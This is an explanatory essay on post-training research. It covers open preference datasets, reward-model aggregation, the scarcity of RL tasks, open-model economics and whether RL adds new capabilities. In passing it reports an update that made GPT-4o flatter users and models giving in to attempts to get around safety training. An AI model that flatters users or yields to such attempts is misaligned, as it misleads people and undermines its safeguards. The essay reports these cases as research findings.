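Some behaviors may not come from any small set of examples. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026) describes tests on Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning data. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 25,000 examples, scored each by how likely it was to contribute to a behavior, removed the highest-scoring ones and trained again. Many broad behaviors reappeared even when they trained only on coding or only on reasoning. Their best guess was that almost any such data shifts the model into acting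 like an assistant, and the behaviors come with that role. Refusals were the main exception and seemed much easier to filter out.

Goodfire's clearest successes also involved the refusal of harmful requests, so those results may make tracing look easier than it usually is. Still, the researchers needed public data to discover that filtering often fails.

Another objection is that companies can look for causes themselves. Goodfire's methods would work just as well on private data, and a developer knows its own training better than anyone. But the public then has to rely on the developer's account, and OpenAI's account of the update that made GPT-4o flatter users left the exact cause uncertain. A company could show its data to chosen auditors without releasing it to competitors, but other researchers could not repeat the auditors' work.

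### How preferences differ between people

OpenAI trained InstructGPT on the choices of about 40 contractors. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* to see how much such choices vary. Participants first described themselves and what they wanted from a language model. They then held 8,011 conversations, some about anything they liked and others about their values or controversial subjects. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and participants rated the answers on a sliding scale. The dataset links each rating to a profile of the person who gave it.

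The ranking of the models depended on who was judging. A small Llama model fell seven places when only participants from Asia counted, while Mistral 7B rose seven places among those from Africa. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places in the United States. Some of this is probably noise, because rankings based on random samples of 100 people also varied a good deal. The topic also mattered, as Zephyr-7B did well on controversial subjects but not in unguided conversations.

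Kirk and colleagues then imagined a small panel choosing one model for everyone. Larger representative panels usually made better choices than smaller ones. Panels of 100 white Americans chose models that suited the US sample well on average, but non-white participants were worse off than when a representative panel chose. Even the most popular model in the US sample had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favorite when it appeared with three others.

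Most people did agree that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness are important, with average ratings between 86 and 89 out of 100. They were divided on whether a model should reflect their own values, with an average of 54 and a wide spread. The choice of raters therefore probably matters less for a question about tax law than for one about abortion.

### What the judges get to choose from

Recruiting a wider range of judges doesn't help much if all the answers they see are alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey for Meta of 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, with four answers to each. The researchers had edited three to reflect different values, such as traditional, secular or balanced ones, and the fourth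 was a Llama model's usual answer.

People's choices varied widely within every country. The researchers also gave the prompts to 21 language models, and almost all of the English answers leaned toward secular values and individual self-expression. The models' range of values matched only 41% of people's preferences.

This affects preference data because models usually write the answers that people compare. If someone says they are struggling with a loss, one person might want religious comfort and another a secular reply. When all four answers are secular, no choice between them can reveal a wish for the religious one. Zhang and colleagues found a simple remedy, which was to ask one model for four answers "that represent diverse values". The table shows how often a set of four included at least one answer of each kind:

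| Values | Ordinary sampling | Asking for diverse values |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 15% | 60% |
| Survival (economic and physical security) | 30% | 53% |

They also tested whether models could learn particular values from each kind of data. A model fine-tuned on ordinary answers, including PRISM's original ones from 21 models, did little better than its untuned version. A model fine-tuned on the diverse answers won about 70% to 90% of comparisons. GPT-4o both labeled the data and judged the results, so these figures show that models could learn the values, but not whether people would like the resulting models.

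Meta used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Anthropic's public dataset has comparisons by 115 people. About two-thirds of the comparisons in Community Alignment are not in English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts in Community Alignment, so researchers can see where judges disagreed.

### How one reward model hides disagreement

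A reward model gives each answer one score, however much the judges disagree. Suppose 60% of judges rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the others. But if developers collect equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the Bradley-Terry formula gives B the highest score. The best fit is about 0.3 for B, 0 for A and −1.2 for C:

| Pair | What judges chose | What the scores predict |
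|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% chose A | 42% choose A |
| A or C | 60% chose A | 78% choose A |
| B or C | 100% chose B | 82% choose B |

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that fitting the formula in this way ranks answers by their average win rate, a voting rule called the Borda count. A wins 60% of comparisons with B and 60% with C, averaging 60%. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, averaging 70%. C wins 40% against A and 0% against B, averaging 20%.

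The reason lies in how the scores settle. Training raises an answer's score when the answer wins more often than predicted and lowers it when it wins less often. Without any extra penalty on the size of the scores, it stops when, for every answer,

sum over the other answers of (actual win rate − sigmoid(its score − other score)) = 0

In the table, A's predicted rates of 42% and 78% have the same total as its actual rates of 60% and 60%. An answer with a higher score has a better predicted chance against any opponent. The order of the scores must therefore match the order of the average win rates, even when that order is wrong for individual pairs.

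B may well be the better choice, since no judge ranks it last and 40% rank A last. But developers who use the formula have chosen this voting rule, whether they meant to or not. The outcome also depends on which answers they include. A would have won if they had compared only A and B, but adding C, which every judge likes less than B, makes B the winner.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count also gives judges a reason to misreport their preferences. Suppose the 40% really ranked the answers B, A, C. A would then average 80% and B 70%, so A would win. By pretending to prefer C to A, they could lower A's average to 60% and make B win.

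The proof assumes unlimited data and evenly sampled pairs, while real datasets often contain only two answers to a prompt. But pooling people's choices can still hide a minority's needs. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-advice chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. A reward model trained on the users' choices would slightly help most of them but badly harm the students who need the grant.

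Their partial remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer. They tested it on Anthropic's public data, which mixes judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. The model gave wide ranges where the two goals conflicted, even though it wasn't told which judgments were which. Giving less credit to answers with uncertain scores made it much less likely to prefer answers in which a language model gave in to attempts to get around its safety training.

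### Whether publication gives people a say

Publishing preference data does not by itself make it representative. Olmo 3 Think's public preference pairs, for example, contain no human choices. A company could also recruit a representative panel but keep the results private. Kirk and colleagues call participation in projects like theirs "thin", because the people who provide the judgments rarely share in the benefits. The judgments' effect still depends on whoever trains the model.

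Because PRISM and Community Alignment are public, a developer can give more weight to an underrepresented group, or train separate models for people with different preferences. This requires publishing information about the judges, which puts their privacy at risk. PRISM's participants discussed subjects such as religion and abortion. Kirk and colleagues replaced the participants' names with codes but acknowledge that some risk remains. Publishing only a summary of who the judges were and what options they were given would be safer, but nobody could use it to retrain the reward model.

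### Why training tasks are scarce

The third premise is that open research depends on shared material. In *There is no posttraining data commons*, David Hall (2026), who works on the Marin models at Open Athena, argues that the most important kind is missing. He points out that developers trained early language models on Wikipedia, public code, online forums and archived web pages. People had made this material for other reasons, so developers had to clean it but not create it.

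Reinforcement learning needs tasks that a model can attempt repeatedly. Hall lists four parts of such a task: a world to act in, an intent, tools, and a grader that checks whether the model succeeded. People rarely record all four when they do a job. Programmers come closest, because they save old versions of their code, describe the problems they are fixing, and write automatic tests.

Even there, most of the material is unusable. SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks, began with about 90,000 proposed changes to 12 Python projects. Only 11,407 of them had been accepted, were linked to a described problem and came with tests, and only 2,294 of those would run as tasks. OpenAI later hired 93 Python developers to check 1,699 of the tasks, and they flagged more than two-thirds for removal. OpenAI kept 500, and a later audit found that about a sixth of these were also broken.

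Hall compares this work to manufacturing. If he is right, someone will have to pay to build an open collection of tasks. Small groups can't easily do this alone, which is a reason to share the results but also to doubt that enough people will contribute.

Preference data is easier to find. NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets, for example, contain answers that people rated for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, and their license allows commercial use. HelpSteer2, from 2024, has about 10,000 pairs of answers. NVIDIA gains when other companies train models, because many of them use its chips. Lambert says large companies support open models partly for this kind of reason, because they want the products used with their own to cost less.

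Lambert is a leading advocate of open models and has a stake in the debate. He co-led Olmo at Ai2 and now runs Trillium Labs, a new nonprofit for post-training research. The lab's early profile on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, listed him as its only member. In *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models*, Lambert (2026) says published research has largely neglected subjects such as open reinforcement learning environments and character training. He also says it isn't clear who will keep paying for new generations of open models.

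### Cost, commercial value and the lag

Good human judgments are expensive. Meta paid Community Alignment's annotators between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. Releasing the data costs much less, but gives competitors for free what the company paid to collect. If every company waits for another to collect the data, too little will be collected.

This is a strong reason for a company to keep its data private, and the leading developers are unlikely to release theirs voluntarily. It is a weaker argument against open data in general. Kirk and colleagues describe such data as a public good, and governments, charities or companies with other sources of income usually pay for public goods. Much of the work described here fits that pattern, since Ai2 and Open Athena are nonprofits and Meta and NVIDIA make most of their money elsewhere.

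Open models also lag in performance. Snowball trails the best open-weight models of its size, and the leading closed models are further ahead. A cause that researchers find in an open model may not apply to a closed one trained on different data with far more reinforcement learning. Goodfire found the same loss of safety in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, which suggests that some findings apply to other models, but all four models were trained on Ai2's data.

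The risk of misuse is mainly an argument against releasing weights, since people can retrain a downloaded model to remove its safeguards and the developer can't recall the copies.

### Dependence on Chinese open-weight models

Concern about China has recently added a political reason to support American open models. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China released a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models. The committees had examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

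The chairmen found that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the best American ones. The chairmen fear a repeat of the experience with the Chinese company Huawei, whose equipment spread through American phone networks before Congress set up a $5 billion program to replace it and similar equipment. They also warn that the models' terms of use are getting stricter. Lambert cites Kimi K3, whose license requires companies that sell access to the model to make a separate agreement once they pass a $20 million threshold.

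The comparison with Huawei has limits. A company that has downloaded a model can keep running it under its original license, even if the developer stops releasing new models. The company depends on the developer mostly for future versions, though replacing a model built into many products would still take work.

The chairmen say the United States lacks an open-weight model that can compete on price and performance, and they do not conclude that open models are a mistake. Their first set of recommendations is titled "Build the American Alternative". Congress was already considering a bill to promote American open-source models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

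This supports the argument that competition needs open models, but American open weights would solve only part of the problem the chairmen describe. They also warn that a model carries its developers' "priorities, assumptions, and choices", and that ordinary tests may miss differences in how it behaves. Both concerns also apply to an American model whose training data is private. Goodfire found the fan fiction about dying fish by reading the preference data, which is possible only with a fully open model.

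Ai2 used answers from Alibaba's Qwen models in Olmo 3 Think's preference pairs, so even a fully open American model can depend on Chinese ones. But because Ai2 released the pairs and the code, another developer could replace those answers with an American model's and measure the effect.

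## What preference tuning added to model capabilities

"Capability" can mean that people prefer a model's answers, that the model scores higher on tests, or that it solves problems its base model couldn't solve even in many attempts. Preference tuning clearly produced answers that people liked better. Its effect on test scores has ranged from almost nothing to several points. Whether it lets a model solve new problems is much less certain, partly because researchers have mostly studied that question with RLVR.

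### Popular answers and test scores

Labelers preferred a small InstructGPT model's answers to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times larger, but they were judging how well the answers suited customers. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains a better test of knowledge because it compares the same model before and after RLHF. On multiple-choice questions from professional and academic exams, the base model averaged 73.7% and the tuned model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's exam performance came mainly from pretraining.

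Such exams may understate what tuning adds, because the model only has to pick a letter, not organize an answer or know when to stop. RLHF did greatly improve scores on TruthfulQA, the test built around popular myths, but OpenAI had not checked whether the RLHF data overlapped with the test's questions.

Post-training also worsened GPT-4's calibration, which is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives its chosen answers a probability of 70%, about 70% of them are right. The base model came close to this on part of MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but the post-trained model was much less well calibrated.

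Rewards for correct answers can encourage this kind of overconfidence. Suppose a question has two options, and option A is right in 70% of similar cases. If a right answer earns 1, always choosing A earns 0.7 on average. Choosing A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Training therefore pushes the probability of A toward 100%, and only the KL penalty counteracts this.

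Test scores can rise much more when developers rework all of post-training. Ai2 released two versions of OLMoE Instruct, a small assistant, and changed little between them except the post-training. According to Lambert, the average on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48. Preference tuning can't be credited with all 13 points, because his definition of post-training also includes supervised fine-tuning, RLVR and a late phase of training on high-quality text. Both versions were also finished assistants, so the comparison is between an older recipe and a newer one. When Ai2 tested each stage separately in Tülu 3, DPO raised the 8B model's average by about 4 points.

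### The superficial alignment hypothesis

If exam scores hardly change, tuning may mainly teach a model how to present what it already knows. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training teaches it which formats to use with people. If that is right, a small set of good examples should be enough to tune a model.

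To test this, they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 examples, with no preference tuning. They took 750 examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and wrote most of the others themselves. Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other assistants on 300 prompts:

| Other assistant | LIMA's answer was equal or better |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 43% |
| Claude | 46% |
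| Bard (Google) | 58% |
| text-davinci-003 (OpenAI, trained with RLHF) | 65% |

These shares include ties, and people generally preferred GPT-4 and Claude. But LIMA also did better than a model that Zhou and colleagues had fine-tuned from the same base on 52,000 examples. Adding 30 sample conversations greatly improved LIMA's handling of longer exchanges.

The experiment is good evidence that a strong base model needs few examples to become a pleasant assistant. It is weaker evidence about knowledge and reasoning, because the judges only picked the answer they preferred and many prompts were everyday requests, such as planning a trip. Some behaviors also seem to need more than a few examples. With 13 safety examples in its training data, LIMA responded safely to 6 of 10 malicious prompts.

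Part of the difficulty in settling the question is that the hypothesis never defined "knowledge" or "superficial". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, proposed a measure:

complexity of a task, given a model = length of the shortest program that uses the model and reaches a target score

The program can include training examples, changes to the model's parameters or a prompt. Nobody can compute the shortest possible program, so the researchers looked for short ones that worked. For SmolLM3 and Olmo 3, 151 kilobytes was enough for strong results on some of the math, translation and instruction-following tasks. Pretraining made strong performance possible, but getting the best results from a base model usually took megabytes or gigabytes. After post-training, programs several orders of magnitude shorter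 were enough.

This measure counts only the length of the finished program, not the work of finding it. If a huge reinforcement learning run ended in a small change to the parameters, the task would still count as simple. So a short program doesn't show that the training was easy or that a few examples could have replaced it.

### The elicitation view and where it may fail

Lambert holds a related view, which he calls the elicitation theory of post-training. On this view, the base model sets most of the potential, and post-training draws it out by strengthening useful behaviors. He compares the base model to the chassis of a Formula 1 car. The best teams gain more from adjustments during a season than from a new chassis, but they still need a good chassis.

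He thinks *LIMA* is based on an important and correct intuition but led readers to the wrong conclusion. A few thousand examples can raise scores on chat tests such as AlpacaEval, but the gains don't always extend to harder tasks. He also points out that reinforcement learning on some math problems can teach a base model to write out long reasoning, which improves its scores on a range of reasoning tests, and a change that large is hard to call superficial.

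Lambert expects his theory to hold only for fairly light post-training, and leading developers now do far more than that. By 2026, single experiments on scaling up reinforcement learning took 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, about as much as the entire reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3.1 Think 32B.

Developers' heavy spending on reinforcement learning shows that they find it worthwhile, but not whether models improve by learning something new or by becoming more reliable. Lambert (2026) treats this as an open question in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*.

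### Counting successes over many attempts

One way to separate the two is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then for that problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With one attempt, this measures reliability. With hundreds, it comes closer to measuring which problems the model can solve at all. Training can raise one and lower the other. Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. After training, the rates are 90% and 0.1%:

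| Attempts | Base, A | Base, B | Base, average | Trained, A | Trained, B | Trained, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 2% | 16% | 90% | 0.1% | 45% |
| 16 | 100% | 28% | 64% | 100% | 2% | 51% |
| 256 | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 23% | 61% |

The trained model's success rate is almost three times as high with one attempt but much lower with 256. This could happen because the policy so rarely solves B. If it writes eight answers to each problem, there is an 85% chance that all its answers to B are wrong, so B usually contributes nothing to the update. Updates from problems like A can also make the policy less likely to use the approach that worked on B.

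Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in math, programming and problems with images. In one experiment they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 difficult math problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
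| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in reliability came in the first 150 steps, while most of the loss came later. On a different test, the 2024 AIME, a trained 7-billion-parameter model solved 19 of the 30 problems when given many attempts. Its base model solved those 19 and four others. On about 50 programming problems, however, a trained model solved one that its starting model had missed.

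With so many attempts, a model might reach a right answer by luck. To check this, Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the hardest grade-school problems it had solved. For 24 of 25, at least one solution used sound reasoning. Lucky answers are also unlikely in programming, where the code has to pass every test.

Distillation had a different effect. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts each was allowed. It learned from a stronger model's reasoning, whereas a model trained with reinforcement learning learns only from its own answers.

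These experiments used RLVR, but preference tuning probably has a similar limit, because an answer that starts out very unlikely usually stays unlikely under the RLHF objective.

Later work has mostly found the same thing on standard math tests. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a small Qwen model after training solved 29 problems it had missed before, but the base model could solve all 29 within 64 attempts. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) focuses on problems that base models fail even with 1,024 attempts, and reports that reinforcement learning had made only a modest number of them solvable.

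### When training does reach new problems

One reply is that pass@k overstates base models' ability. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer were right. An 8-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning, with some checks by hand. By this standard, a trained 32-billion-parameter Qwen model stayed ahead of its base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME for up to 1,024 attempts. The difference was less clear on two easier tests, and training brought no improvement on another test that included many physics problems. Lucky answers may therefore explain part of the pattern in math, but can't easily explain it in programming.

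A more direct reply is to find problems that the starting model can't solve and train it until it can. Ordinary RLVR has trouble with this. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a proof that no algorithm of this kind can make progress if the model never produces a right answer.

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) got around this by giving partial credit. They invented a programming language for puzzles about sorting colored tapes, so the solutions could not have been in the pretraining data. Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed all 12,800 attempts at one type of puzzle (128 attempts at each of 100 test puzzles), so its average success rate was probably below 1 in 4,000.

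Training the model by rewarding only complete solutions achieved nothing. The researchers then rewarded programs for the share of tests they passed. This stopped helping after about 100 steps, when the model still solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. They then switched to rewarding only complete solutions, and the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps before jumping to nearly 100%.

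This result is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can do more than make existing solutions more reliable. The result depended on a reward that gave credit for partial progress, which many tasks lack. In other experiments by Sun and colleagues, trained skills transferred to harder versions of a task and to new combinations of those skills, but they transferred poorly to problems that needed a different kind of solution.

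The two sides may be studying problems of different difficulty. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained small models from scratch so that they knew exactly what the training data contained. The pretraining problems needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. On new problems of the same length, reinforcement learning improved the success rate with one attempt but not with 128. When the researchers instead used reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could only sometimes solve, the success rate with 128 attempts rose on the longer problems. It did not rise when they trained on problems far beyond the base model's range.

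The models had only 100 million parameters, so the exact boundaries may not apply to larger ones. Still, the result explains why standard math tests, which resemble a lot of pretraining data, show so little expansion. It also suggests training on problems that the model usually fails but occasionally solves, and choosing harder ones as it improves.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers another explanation, in which reinforcement learning improves simple skills and the model combines them into solutions it could not reach before. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right 60% of the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 27,000 attempts. If training raises the rate to 95% per step, it solves the problem 36% of the time. So a model can gain what is in practice a new ability just by becoming more reliable at each step.

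Tasks that use tools often have this structure. To find the nationality of a film's director, an agent must first search for the director's name and then use the result in a second search. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen assistant on 200 search questions, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with GRPO. They then counted how many of 100 new problems of each type it could solve at least once in 64 attempts:

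| Type of problem | Starting model | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math, no search | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two separate searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

After reinforcement learning, the model could solve five dependent search problems that it couldn't solve before, and could no longer solve one that it could. The training may have added some search ability, but the same model also gained three math problems and lost three others without any math training, so a few changes could be due to chance.

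A larger system, *KARL* (2026), did better with two attempts than its base model did with 16. This is a big practical gain, but 16 attempts are too few to show what the base model can't do. In the math experiments, base models often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to catch up.

These experiments don't establish what happens in the largest training runs. The disputed results come mostly from models with 32 billion parameters or fewer and fairly short training, and even small models seem to gain more from longer runs. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, 2,000 additional steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30% to 41%.

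### Less varied answers

A lower score over many attempts is one sign that a model's answers have become less varied. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's success rate with one attempt by 2.1 points but lowered its success rate with 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%. Less randomness in the output explains only part of such losses. When Yue and colleagues made a trained model's output as random as the base model's, it still solved fewer problems than the base model over many attempts.

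Preference tuning has a similar effect on ordinary writing. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), by Robert Kirk and colleagues, compares RLHF with supervised fine-tuning on summarization and instruction-following tasks. RLHF worked better on prompts unlike the training data, and its advantage grew as the prompts differed more from that data. But its answers were much less varied.

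Under the RLHF objective, a slight preference can cause this. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to suggest any of ten story ideas, and one idea earns a reward 0.3 higher than the others. With β at 0.1, the best policy multiplies that idea's relative probability by exp(3), or about 20. Its share rises from 10% to 69%, even though judges would prefer it to any one of the others only 57% of the time.

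Models from different developers also often give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests, according to *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The survey behind Community Alignment had found that models' values were similar too. Preference tuning may contribute to this similarity, particularly when developers use the same AI judges or datasets. But the models also share much of their pretraining text, and comparing finished assistants can't separate the two causes.

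Less variety does little harm to someone who wants one reliable answer to a tax question. It matters more for brainstorming and for methods such as best-of-N sampling, which work only if the samples differ.

### Forgetting old skills

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found that models forget less under reinforcement learning than under supervised fine-tuning. Their explanation, which they call "RL's Razor", is that a new task usually has many good solutions, and that reinforcement learning on the model's own answers tends to find one close to what the model already does.

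Suppose a task has two correct methods. The starting model uses method A 30% of the time and method B 10% of the time, and fails otherwise. Reinforcement learning that rewards both methods equally could end with A at 75% and B at 25%, keeping their original ratio. The KL divergence from the starting model would be log(1/0.4), or 0.92. If a teacher's examples all use method B, supervised fine-tuning would raise the use of B to 100%, and the KL divergence would be log(1/0.1), or 2.30. Both models would solve the task every time, but the supervised model would have changed much more.

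Zhai and colleagues' experiment partly fits this account. They used the same 200 questions for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. On dependent searches, the supervised fine-tuned model failed seven problems that the starting model could solve and solved only three new ones. However, it solved five more math problems than the starting model.

Reinforcement learning can still cause serious forgetting, as InstructGPT's losses in translation showed.
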